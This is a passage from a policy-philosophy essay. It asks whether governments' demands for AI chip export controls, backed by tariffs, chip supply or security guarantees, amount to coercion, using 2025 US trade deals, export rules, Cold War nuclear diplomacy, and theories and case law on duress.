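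A government acts for its citizens and has a duty to protect them. So if the pressure is severe enough, it makes sense to say that one country coerced another, even though nobody used force against the minister who signed. This does not apply when a minister signs to survive the next election.

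## The baseline for market access, chip supply and security guarantees

The moral baseline is easiest to apply in trade, where governments have written down much of what they owe one another. They have written down very little about chip supply, and most of their promises of military protection let a state withdraw after giving notice. A demand for the same AI control can therefore be a threat or an offer, depending on whether the leverage is market access, chips or military protection.

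### What trading partners have promised

Almost every large trading country belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have all accepted the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article II of the GATT forbids each member to charge more than the maximum duties, called bound rates, that its schedule lists for each product. Under Article I, a member that gives one country a lower duty must give every other member the same, which is called most-favoured-nation treatment. The main exception is for trade agreements whose parties drop duties on substantially all the trade between them.

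The security exception, Article XXI, also lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, for instance over arms supplies or in wartime. The United States invoked national security when China, Canada and Brazil complained to the WTO about its 2025 tariffs, and argued that no WTO panel could review such a matter. Dunoff and Pollack (2025), in *The Trump Administration’s Trade Policy and the International Trading System*, note that panels have consistently rejected this argument. But a win before a panel achieves little, because the losing side can leave the case unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

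An exporting country has an entitlement that it cannot easily enforce. The entitlement is still enough to set the moral baseline, just as an employer still owes an unpaid wage after the labour court has closed. Enforcement matters more to the separate question of what alternatives the country had.

Suppose a large country has promised to cap its furniture tariff at 5% but currently charges 3%. It wants a smaller country that exports furniture to ban the resale of AI chips. The table lists what the large country might do if the smaller one refuses.

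| If the smaller country refuses, the large one | Compared with what the smaller country expected | Compared with what the large country promised |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the duty from 3% to 15% | Threat | Threat |
| Raises the duty from 3% to 5%, for all countries | Threat | Offer |
| Keeps the duty at 3%, having proposed to drop it to zero | Offer | Offer |
| Keeps a duty of 15% that it imposed five years ago, having proposed to drop it to 3% | Offer | Threat |

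Raising a tariff above the promised rate is a threat on either baseline. Declining to lower a tariff already within the promise is an offer on either, because the smaller country keeps everything it had and everything it was due. The baselines give different results for a rise to 5%, which leaves the smaller country worse off than before but is within the promise. They also give different results for keeping the old 15% duty, which the large country never had a right to impose.

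The equal-treatment rule also means that the large country cannot lawfully raise the duty to 5% for one member alone, and raising it for everybody is a clumsy way to press one government. Nor can it lawfully drop the duty to zero for that country alone, outside a proper trade agreement. Such a cut would still be an offer to the smaller country, but at the expense of rival furniture exporters to whom the large country had promised the same terms.

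States owe one another more than their treaties require. The Trump administration justified its tariffs by a lack of reciprocity, meaning that other countries kept American goods out more than America kept out theirs. Even if that complaint is fair, its trading partners were still entitled to hold the United States to its WTO tariff ceilings in 2025. A WTO member that thinks its ceilings are too low can renegotiate them, normally by compensating the countries that lose, or it can give notice and leave, and the United States did neither that year.

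### The tariffs of 2025 and the European Union

In April 2025 the United States announced a 10% tariff on goods from nearly every country, and higher "reciprocal" rates of 11% to 50% for 57 economies, based on their trade surpluses with the United States. A week later it suspended the higher rates to allow time for negotiation. In July President Trump threatened the EU with a 30% tariff from 1 August. The two sides announced a deal on 27 July and published its terms in August in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). Under the deal, most European goods faced a 15% tariff.

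The administration was open about using tariffs as leverage. The White House had called them "a powerful, proven source of leverage" in February, and the April order allowed the president to raise or lower each country's rate. *The “America First Trade Policy” in Practice* (Arato, Claussen and Meyer, 2025) describes how government lawyers later defended the tariffs in American courts. The president had imposed them under a law for national emergencies, and the lawyers argued that the bargaining power the tariffs created connected them to the emergency. Nozick's condition that the proposer chooses a consequence partly to make refusal worse is usually hard to prove against a government, but here the government offered the proof in its own defence.

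What was the EU's baseline? Counting only tariffs, and leaving aside what the EU promised in return, accepting meant 15% and refusing meant 30%.

| Baseline | Tariff | Accepting (15%) | Refusing (30%) | Kind of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US tariff, January 2025 | 2.4% | Worse | Worse | Threat |
| Rate announced for the EU, April 2025 | 20% | Better | Worse | Mixed proposal |
| Rate threatened, July 2025 | 30% | Better | No change | Offer |

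The 2.4% figure, which Dunoff and Pollack take from the Yale Budget Lab, is an average for imports from all countries, so it is only a rough guide to what Europeans were paying.

The 30% tariff cannot serve as the baseline, because it was what Trump said he would impose if the EU refused. If a threatened penalty could be the baseline, a robber's demand would count as an offer, since the victim is better off handing over a wallet than being shot. The 20% tariff has a stronger claim because Washington had published it as a rule, but Washington suspended it after a week in order to bargain over it. That leaves the position before the tariffs, which the EU's treaty rights also support as the baseline. Dunoff and Pollack find that the rates in the new deals exceed the ceilings the United States had accepted, and that charging different partners different rates breaks the rule of equal treatment.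 The EU therefore faced a threat on both the expectation baseline and the moral baseline.

Zamani and de Waele (2025), in *The EU-US Trade Deal, Mob Rule and the Way Forward*, go further and call the deal the result of economic coercion, with one side holding a knife to the other's throat. They want the EU to withdraw from it and use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law drafted between 2021 and 2023 for this sort of situation. But if the EU's bargaining position is as strong as they say, it could have refused the deal. On Wertheimer's two-part test, the deal would then not count as coerced, because even a wrongful threat does not coerce someone who has a reasonable alternative.

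The AI passage is in point 5 of the joint statement, in a paragraph about energy. The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to work with the United States on adopting "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States", so that technology does not leak to "destinations of concern". Once the EU has adopted them, Washington is to try to make the chip sales easier. Point 19 adds cooperation on export controls but gives no detail.

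The text does not make the 15% rate depend on these security rules. It has only two important explicit conditions. The United States will cut its duties on European cars once the EU formally introduces legislation to lower its own tariffs, and it will help with chip exports once the EU has the security requirements. Read literally, the text makes chip supply the leverage for the AI control. But the two sides negotiated and published the points as a package, and the EU would have faced the higher tariff if it had rejected that package. Reading the deal as a package is probably closer to how the negotiators saw it, though nobody can show that the EU would have lost its tariff terms by rejecting point 5 alone.

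The framework is not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) notes. Zamani and de Waele conclude that the EU could go back on its promises without breaking a treaty. Likewise, according to Dunoff and Pollack, none of the six preliminary deals of mid-2025 stops Washington from returning to the tariff rates it had threatened, so a partner that signed still faces that threat.

### Conditions of sale and demands on one government

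A Korean company that cannot meet the rules of the EU's AI Act loses sales in the EU. If it used to sell there freely, it is worse off than it expected to be, so the Act looks like a threat on the expectation baseline. It does not look like one on the moral baseline, because no exporter has a right to sell goods free of the rules that local firms must obey. WTO members' main duty to one another on such rules is not to favour home products over foreign ones, or one country's products over another's. The Act also requires nothing of the Korean government, and the company can sell a different product at home.

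In July 2025 Trump put an extra 40% tariff on roughly half of Brazil's exports to the United States because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The order applied only to Brazil and concerned its courts, and Brazilian exporters could do nothing to comply with it.

General wording does not make a demand innocent, however. The government must also apply its rule to everyone who fits the description. An American order of March 2025 allowed a 25% tariff on any country that imported Venezuelan oil. Trump threatened buyers of Russian oil in similar terms, but in August he imposed the tariff only on India, and not on China or any other buyer. AI controls could be applied in either way. If Washington tightened chip licensing for every country that lets restricted chips through to China, including its friends, that would be close to a condition of sale. Tightening it only for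 the country whose signature it wanted would be a demand on that one government, even if the rule was written in general language.

The United States also objects to Europe's digital rules. Less than a week after the joint statement, Trump announced further tariffs on countries with digital taxes or digital regulations. Canada had already dropped its digital services tax in June to revive trade talks that he had broken off. The American complaint is that such measures are general on paper but fall mostly on American companies. It is fair to raise this about any law that mainly affects foreign companies, but the AI Act withstands the complaint better than a tax on a few large platforms would, because it binds European developers on the same terms.

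### Chips and the habit of buying them

No treaty lists the chips that one country must sell to another, but Article XI of the GATT generally bars members from restricting exports by quota or licence. Governments that license chip exports therefore have to rely on the security exception. Their case for it is stronger than that of a government that puts tariffs on furniture, because armies and intelligence services use advanced chips. If the exception holds, a foreign buyer has no right to the next shipment, and a supplier that asks for AI controls in return for chips is making an offer rather than a threat when judged against the moral baseline.

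On the expectation baseline, a state that puts new conditions on existing supply is usually making a threat. The large state in the invented chip example was doing so when its sales would otherwise have continued. Companies that have bought American chips for years have planned data centres and power supplies around them.

A long history of buying from a supplier does not by itself create a right to keep buying, just as a regular customer cannot demand that a shop stay open. The case is different when the supplier has encouraged the customer to depend on it, as the United States does when it invites other countries to build on its full range of AI technology. A government that accepted the invitation and faced a new US demand after its data centres were built could reasonably say that the United States owed it more than it owed a country that had not accepted.

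The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's framework of January 2025, raises the harder question of whether a state can create a restriction and then count its removal as an offer. Kelley Drye's law-firm summary, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), describes a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips and new controls on the weights (learned numerical values) of the most advanced closed AI models. The rule's exceptions let eighteen close partners go on buying much as before. Ten of them were EU members, while the other seventeen EU countries faced numerical limits, as did most of the world. The White House announced that a government could double its country's allowance by signing an arrangement to align its export controls and technology security with America's.

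Compared with the day after the rule appeared, the proposal was an offer, because a country that signed would gain chips and one that declined would be no worse off. Compared with the day before, when countries could buy as many chips as they liked, it was a threat to any country that was going to need more than the limit allowed, because declining would leave that country short. On the moral baseline it is an offer on either day, provided that nobody has a right to American chips.

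A state should not be able to turn a threat into an offer by imposing a restriction first and later offering to lift it in return for agreement. A landlord who changes the locks on Monday and offers tenants a key on Tuesday in return for a favour has made a single proposal. But a restriction can also have its own justification. If the landlord changed the locks after a burglary and asks only that tenants register their keys, the offer is much less objectionable. It helps to ask whether the supplier would keep the restriction if nobody signed, and whether the condition for lifting it is related to the danger that justified it.

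The conditions for relief under the Diffusion Rule were related to the danger. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described the purpose of its changes as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI", and the arrangements on offer dealt with export controls and security, not beef or car tariffs. It is impossible to know whether Washington would have kept the limits if no country had signed, because a new administration dropped the rule within four months. Countries with no record of passing chips to China had the best grounds for complaint, since it could look to them as if Washington had restricted their access in order to bargain over restoring it.

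Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. Shortly before then, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The bureau also promised a replacement. It formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), according to which the rule was never enforced.

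The EU made its deal during the eighteen months when the rule was formally in force but had no effect. American help with chip exports is valuable only if something would otherwise obstruct them. In August 2025 the main possible obstacles were the existing rule, which officials had been ordered to ignore, and a replacement that had not been published. The EU may have been seeking protection against future restrictions by the United States, its own supplier.

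The November 2026 rule extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. The rule is much looser than the Diffusion Rule, which covered the whole world but existed only on paper, and stricter than the conditions under which buyers in the five countries had actually been getting chips. Actual sales are the better guide to what a country expected, so the five have lost something, including Malaysia, which had signed a trade agreement with Washington a year earlier. The baseline is also hard to set for the Gulf states' chip deals, because Washington already required licences there before it negotiated over them.

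The bureau also warns that it will consider penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the American export-control system. These penalties do not all have the same baseline. A new licence requirement withdraws something the United States arguably never owed, while an import restriction may well break a promise it made in the WTO. Whether the warning is a wrongful threat therefore depends on which penalty officials have in mind, and they have not committed to one.

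### Protection, new and existing

A state not allied with the United States has no claim to American troops. If Washington proposed to defend it in return for AI controls, the state could decline and be no worse off than before, so the proposal would be an offer on either baseline, even if the state badly needed the protection.

Threatening to leave an alliance clearly counts as a threat on the expectation baseline, since allies plan on continued protection. Whether it counts as one on the moral baseline is less clear. A NATO member can leave on a year's notice, and the American treaties with Japan and South Korea have similar clauses. None of these treaties sets a number of troops. A protector that gives notice or brings a division home therefore breaks no treaty promise, but one that stayed in the alliance and abandoned an ally under attack would break the central promise.

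The baseline should also take into account what the ally has given up in the meantime. When West Germany joined NATO in the mid-1950s, its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, pledged that it would not produce nuclear weapons. A country that has gone without a weapon because another state promised to defend it has relied heavily on that promise, so a threat to leave harms it more than it would harm a country that had never relied on anyone.

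West Germany is also the main case in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015), which studies how protectors use such threats and covers the country's interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy argued that an exposed ally will want nuclear weapons even with a security guarantee, because it can never be sure that its protector will defend it. The usual view was that the guarantee reassures allies enough to give up their nuclear ambitions. To stop the ally, Gerzhoy argued, the protector has to threaten to abandon it and also promise to keep protecting it if it gives way. Success depends on how heavily the ally relies on the protector's forces. *Article Review 50* (Miller 2016) points out that, according to the study, twelve of the 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

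A demand that an ally give up nuclear weapons is still a threat when the protector promises to continue its protection, because the ally would lose its defender by refusing and would only keep the protection it already had by complying. If the protector adds something, such as extra troops, the proposal combines a threat with an offer. *Coercive Nonproliferation*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a Harvard seminar, presents Gerzhoy's work as a challenge to theories that assume nuclear choices are voluntary.

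In September 1962 President Kennedy told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if Germany began a nuclear weapons programme the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". The declassified record, included in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, is good evidence that Kennedy was willing to consider withdrawal. But he was talking to the British, and his remark could not have coerced West Germany unless its government heard of it. There may also have been little to stop, since an American intelligence estimate of June 1963 found no sign that West Germany planned a nuclear force of its own.

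The United States gave a more direct warning in February 1968, when it wanted West Germany to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat, that if West Germany refused and armed itself, it would split the alliance and enter a dangerous interval that it might not survive. Scholars who doubt that threats decided the matter reply that Barzel left the warning out of his report to Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, and that the government had already decided against having its own nuclear arsenal. Kiesinger never signed. His successor, Willy Brandt, signed in November 1969, soon after taking office, when the Americans had stopped pressing and he wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc. By then both superpowers had made concessions, including a fixed term for the treaty and a role for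 European inspectors. But Kiesinger had conceded that in the end one cannot hold out against a superpower, which supports the view that American pressure mattered.

Miller finds the case for coercion convincing, but asks how much reassurance an ally needs, and why an ally that can foresee the threat would start a weapons programme. Miller's answer to the second question is that West Germany may not have foreseen the pressure, because the United States had no firm reputation for enforcing non-proliferation before the 1970s. The evidence shows that American officials were willing to bring protection into the bargaining and that West German leaders knew how much they depended on it, but it does not settle whether a threat to leave produced the signature.

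There is much less evidence on AI controls, and no public record of a government making its protection of an ally conditional on one. The EU-US joint statement mentions NATO in its point on European purchases of American weapons, but it does not tie American protection to those purchases or to the technology security rules. The nearest precedent is from 2019, when the American ambassador in Berlin warned that the United States might share less intelligence with Germany if the Chinese company Huawei helped build its 5G network. The claim that allies accepted AI controls for fear of losing American troops is an inference from their dependence on the United States. It may be right, because such conditions can be set in private, and Kennedy's remark to Thorneycroft took decades to become public.

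### When threats become normal

An unfair tariff can come to look normal simply by lasting, but a powerful state can also deliberately change expectations much faster. A 15% tariff on European goods would have been a shock in January 2025. By August, after Washington had announced rates of 20% and 30%, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen could defend 15% as the way to avoid a trade war, and the next round of bargaining would start from that rate. Dunoff and Pollack find the same pattern in all six deals, with partners accepting rates far above what they had paid at the start of the year but below what Washington had threatened.

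Reputation has a similar effect. If Miller is right, American pressure could still surprise West Germany in the 1960s, but an ally that knew the record twenty years later would have expected it. If that expectation sets the baseline, a protector known for threatening its allies would hardly count as threatening them, which cannot be right.

The obvious fix is to set the baseline at what the recipient expected before the proposer started using its leverage, not at what it expected when it signed. For the EU, that means the start of 2025. This date applies even if the April tariffs had nothing to do with AI and the demand for technology security rules came later, because the administration designed the tariffs as leverage for whatever it might want, with rates that the president could adjust as partners made concessions. A state that creates general-purpose leverage cannot include it in the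 baseline when it finds a new use for it.

Choosing a date doesn't always settle the baseline. Trump put a 25% tariff on steel in his first term. President Biden kept it but negotiated exceptions for some countries, and Trump cancelled the exceptions in February 2025 and later doubled the rate. A steel exporter's normal position could be the one before the first tariff, the one under the exceptions, or something in between. The written promise is more useful in this case, because the ceiling on steel duties that the United States had promised stayed the same when the tariffs changed. The main advantage of basing the baseline on entitlements rather than expectations is that repeated threats don't change what a state is entitled to.

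Even entitlements can erode, though more slowly. A country that accepts a special American rate joins in breaking the rule of equal treatment, and Dunoff and Pollack worry that the WTO will become a "zombie" organisation that still meets while governments ignore it. They also observe that other trading nations have mostly not followed the United States in rejecting the WTO's rules. As long as that remains true, a bound rate is a real promise. No such schedule exists for chips or troops, so the baseline there has to rest mostly on the dated expectation, which counts for more where the proposer encouraged the other state to rely on it.

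The baseline should move when circumstances change for reasons independent of the demand, but not when the proposer makes the alternative worse to get agreement. If a factory fire halves the output of a chip, or investigators find that one port is sending thousands of chips to China, a country cannot insist on last year's supply.

In late July 2025, a European trade minister deciding whether to support the deal was right to compare its 15% tariff with the 30% the United States threatened to charge if the EU refused. But judging how freely the EU agreed requires comparing 15% with the tariffs European exporters paid before the threats began and with those the United States had promised to charge.

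## When a state can reasonably refuse

A country can face a real and wrongful threat and still be able to refuse. In the summer of 2025 Brazil refused to drop its prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro. The United States imposed a tariff, and Brazil's supreme court still convicted him in September. Under Wertheimer's two-part test, a wrongful proposal is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable alternative, meaning no other option it could fairly be expected to take.

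Ministers who sign something unpopular often say that they had no choice. They may mean that refusing was impossible, that it would have done the country great harm, or that it would have done more harm than anyone could fairly ask the country to bear. Only the third meaning meets the condition.

### Impossible, costly, or too much to ask

A government can almost always refuse to sign an agreement. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wrote in the 1980s about whether workers are forced to sell their labour, observed that people who say they were forced rarely mean that they had no alternative at all. A worker who would starve without a bad job can still turn it down, but has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, and for Cohen that is enough to make the choice forced.

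Ministers usually think about what their state would lose by refusing, but a state can lose as much by turning down a generous offer as by defying a threat. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, makes the general point that an option has to be unacceptable on its own merits, not just far worse than another option.

Colburn was developing the work of the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who argued in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that giving people options is not enough to make their choices voluntary. A choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard. Olsaretti gave the example of two women. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and stays only because she would die trying to cross it. Nobody prevents her from leaving, so she is free to go, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives contentedly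 in a city surrounded by a fence she couldn't get through. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily, because the fence is not her reason for staying. A government that could buy chips only from American companies, and would have chosen them anyway, is in Wendy's position.

It is hard to decide which options count as acceptable. According to Bornschein's *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022), Olsaretti offers no complete account but thinks that an option is unacceptable if it means going without basic needs such as food, water or shelter. Colburn sets the threshold at a loss that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear, and includes harm to other people whose well-being the chooser treats as their own, so the theory can cover governments, or at least those that care about their citizens. On the basic-needs standard, a threat to close a poor country's main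 export market might force it to agree, but a threat to withhold advanced chips would force very few countries, because people can eat and keep warm without them.

In Olsaretti's theory, whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the chooser believes. Colburn describes a bank manager, Hilda, who opens a safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded, although it is empty. She acts non-voluntarily even though she could safely have refused. A robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over his money out of pity acts voluntarily, even if the gun is real. A government resembles Hilda if it gives in because it believes a tariff threat that Washington would never have carried out. Outsiders applying Olsaretti's test to a government therefore need evidence of what its cabinet believed, as well as trade figures.

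Governments usually have several reasons for agreeing to controls. Nozick counted people as coerced if they gave in partly to avoid the threatened consequence. For Colburn, a choice is non-voluntary only if avoiding the unacceptable alternatives was the sole reason for it. An ally that fears a tariff and also wants to keep chips away from China's army could therefore be coerced on Nozick's account and choose voluntarily on Colburn's. Colburn's account excuses powerful states too easily, since almost any government can name a second reason for what it did. A better test, from Bornschein's reading of Olsaretti, is whether the chooser would have done the same with acceptable alternatives available.

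Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about whether moral reasons can make a choice non-voluntary. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond may feel that rescuing it is the only acceptable option. Colburn thinks it absurd to call the rescue non-voluntary, and so counts only serious harm to the chooser as making an option unacceptable. Olsaretti replies, in a paper also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, that the moral character of the options can matter too. Colburn's view suits states better. On Olsaretti's view, a government that adopted AI controls because it thought arming an aggressor would be wrong might count as having been forced.

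The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was more interested in whole lives than in single choices. As Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz thought an autonomous person needs the capacity to choose, an adequate number of significant options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he has no say over how his life goes. Similarly, a government that can pick which American company builds its data centres, but must accept the same controls from each, has a choice about a minor matter but none about the controls.

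Raz's man fell into the pit by accident, and no one is keeping him there. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* argues that the difference between interference by other people and natural obstacles matters less to the value of someone's options than most writers suppose. That seems right when the question is what alternatives a state has. A country cut off from chips by an earthquake in Taiwan has no more to choose from than one cut off by an embargo. The cause of the shortage does matter to the other half of Wertheimer's test, which is whether somebody wronged the country.

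Both halves are necessary, since a fair offer of help in an emergency is not coercive. In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier discusses Wertheimer's example of a patient with gangrene, who validly consents to an amputation although the alternative is probably death. Bornschein adds that if a lack of alternatives were enough to cancel a contract, very poor people could make no enforceable contracts, even with one another, and would find it harder to escape poverty. Small states would have the same trouble, since few lenders or suppliers would sign a long agreement with a government that could cancel it by citing its own weakness.

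### Duress in contract law

Judges have had to turn these ideas into rules. American courts often consult the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 175, a party can cancel a contract if the other side's improper threat led it to agree and left it no reasonable alternative.

Under Section 176, improper threats include threats to commit a crime, to have someone prosecuted, to bring a lawsuit in bad faith, and to breach the duty of good faith under an existing contract. Some other threats are improper only if the resulting bargain is unfair. Examples are a threat that, if carried out, would hurt the recipient without much benefiting the person who made it, and a threat made more effective by earlier unfair dealing.

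A reasonable alternative might be a lawsuit, another supplier or, if the threat is trivial, putting up with it. In the best-known American case, *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), the main question was whether Loral could find another supplier. Loral was making radar sets for the US Navy to a strict timetable. Austin, which made some of the precision gears, stopped delivering until Loral agreed to pay more and gave it a second order. Loral asked ten other approved manufacturers. It could eventually have bought gears elsewhere, but none of them could deliver by the deadline, and a lawsuit would have taken too long to save the Navy contract. New York's highest court found duress by four votes to three.

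English law gives the weaker party less help. Pakistan International Airlines was the only airline flying directly between Britain and Pakistan, and Times Travel, a small family business, sold almost nothing but its tickets. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), the airline could end its contract with the agency at a month's notice. After a dispute over unpaid commission, it gave notice, cut the agency's supply of tickets, and offered a new contract on condition that the agency drop its past claims. The agency signed and later asked the courts to set the waiver aside.

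English courts cancel a contract if illegitimate pressure induced a party to sign and left it no alternative, according to *When the Law Says it is Fine to be a Fool* (Esly, 2021). Times Travel plainly had no alternative, but the airline had threatened to do only what it had a right to do, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled against the agency. The judges accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress* stresses that they kept the doctrine narrow, citing only two sets of circumstances. One is using knowledge of a crime to extract an agreement, and the other is using illegitimate means to manoeuvre someone into a weak position and then making them give up a claim. The airline had done neither, and it genuinely believed that it did not owe the commission.

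A country with a single chip supplier is in much the same position as Times Travel. If it has no right to further supply, dependence alone would not get it out of an agreement under this judgment. It would have to show that the supplier created the dependence by illegitimate means, and inviting a customer to buy more is hardly illegitimate. American law might help the country more, because the supplier's earlier unfair dealing can count against it even when the threatened act is lawful.

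Lloyd's Law Reports Plus (2021) lists Ukraine among the interveners in the Times Travel appeal. Ukraine was pleading duress in a dispute over $3 billion it had borrowed from Russia in 2013. In 2023 the same court let Ukraine argue at trial that Russia had threatened it with force, but held that the Russian trade restrictions could not be duress under English law.

### Half of one per cent and ten per cent

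The US Supreme Court has come closest to quantifying how much pressure one government may apply to another. In the 1980s Congress wanted a national drinking age of 21, so it withheld five per cent of certain highway funds from any state with a lower one. South Dakota, which let nineteen-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the court upheld the law as "relatively mild encouragement". The state stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget.

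*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states jointly fund. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend it to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money, which put over ten per cent of the average state's budget at risk. Seven of the nine justices found the threat unconstitutional, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". He declined to say where the limit lay.

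Roberts had other reasons besides size. Congress can attach conditions to new money to make sure that states spend it as intended, but threatening the old money did not control how states spent the new money, so it served only as pressure. The states had also spent decades building agencies, laws and budgets around the old programme. Roberts argued that when they joined it, they could not have foreseen that Congress would later attach a condition so different in kind. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and enacted a larger version, in which case all the money would have been new. Roberts thought this would have been much harder in practice.

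The court let the expansion stand but barred the government from taking away existing funds. States could then refuse the new money and keep what they had, and many did. In 2025 ten states still had not expanded Medicaid, even though the federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering the people an expansion would add.

The same distinction applies to chips. A country that declines a bigger allocation keeps the data centres it has, while one that loses its existing supply also loses the value of what it built around that supply. Losing existing chips is therefore usually much harder to bear than going without the same number of new ones.

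Mitchell Berman, a legal philosopher who writes on coercion, objected in 2013 that the court had confused compulsion with coercion. Compulsion depends on how strong the pressure is, while coercion depends on whether the proposer threatens to do something wrong. Garnett notes that Berman sides with Wertheimer in the argument over moral definitions. The share of a state's budget at stake measures compulsion, and no percentage can make a permissible act wrongful. Berman thought the result in *NFIB* might still be defensible on the ground that Congress would have been withholding the old money to punish states for declining the new programme.

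Berman is right that the size of a loss can't show that a threat was wrongful, but it does help to show whether the recipient could have refused. The two figures are useful for that, but they are shares of a state's budget, not of its economic output. American states spend roughly a tenth of what their economies produce, so ten per cent of a state's budget is about one per cent of its output. Anyone comparing the loss from a threatened tariff with the *NFIB* figure first needs to express both as shares of the same total.

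### When the old order is no longer available

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) describes a kind of power that may involve no threat. If a few strong states can gain by cooperating among themselves, they can go ahead without the rest and change the situation for everyone. The other states would have preferred things to stay as they were, but that is no longer possible. They join because staying outside would be worse.

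One of Gruber's examples is Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada had already agreed on free trade, which gave Canadian exporters an advantage over Mexican ones in the American market. Mexico could no longer choose to compete on the old terms. Gruber argues similarly that Italy joined the European Monetary System in 1979 because Germany and France would have run it without Italy.

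Suppose that two large states found a club whose members adopt the same AI controls and get advanced chips first. Two small states, A and B, must decide whether to join. For each of them, the arrangement before the club was worth 10, joining is worth 6, and staying out while the other joins is worth 2. The club will collapse if both refuse.

| | B joins | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 6, B gets 2 |
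| A refuses | A gets 2, B gets 6 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If A and B had voted beforehand, both would have rejected the club, since each keeps 10 if both refuse and gets 6 if both join. But if A expects B to join, it should join too, because refusing alone would leave it with 2. B reasons the same way, so both join and get 6.

If A thinks B will hold out with probability *p*, refusing is worth 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) to A on average, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above one half. A needs more confidence in each state as the group grows. If nine other states all have to hold out, and each decides independently, A should refuse only if it is about 93% sure of every one of them. A few phone calls between foreign ministries could therefore make a large difference to whether A refuses, and so could a founder's effort to sign states up one at a time.

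Gruber was most interested in founders that go ahead whatever the others do. In that case, the other states can't get back to 10 by refusing together. They could still do better than by joining if they pooled their orders or traded more with one another, and so ended up with more than 6 each.

A's ministers could truthfully say both that joining was in the national interest and that they would have voted against the club. Their signature shows only that they preferred 6 to 2, not how they ranked the old order. Gauthier, borrowing an idea from the law professor Mark Kelman, suggests asking what removed the recipient's first preference. Disease rules out the gangrene patient's first preference, living with both legs, whereas the founders ruled out the small states', which was the old order. The founders may have had a right to do so and may not have meant to pressure anyone. If so, they coerced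 nobody on either Nozick's account or Wertheimer's, but they still got their way because of their power.

Something similar happened to the Netherlands. In 2023 the United States claimed the right to license sales of two older models of ASML's lithography machines to certain Chinese factories, so ASML had to apply to Washington. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for these models, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead. The sales needed a licence either way, so the Dutch could decide only which government would issue it. Dutch ministers also gave security reasons for the change, and they may have meant them.

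The main difficulty in applying Gruber's argument is that it requires evidence that a state really preferred the old order. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, wanted a trade agreement partly to make his own economic reforms hard to reverse. The US Action Plan's advice to build coalitions without waiting for consensus fits Gruber's description, but governments that joined Pax Silica, such as Singapore's, expected to gain from it, and some may have preferred it to what they had before.

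### Questions to ask of a real state

When the leverage is chip supply, a state's ability to refuse depends partly on who else sells chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the world's AI chips. The largest supplier elsewhere is Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million of its Blackwell processors in four quarters. These come two to a package, so that is about three million packages, each considerably faster than Huawei's chip.

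In Cohen's example, several people are in a locked room with a key that will let only one of them out. Each is free to leave, provided the others don't try, but the group is not. Similarly, one small country might manage to replace American chips with Huawei's, but twenty countries could not all do it on those production figures.

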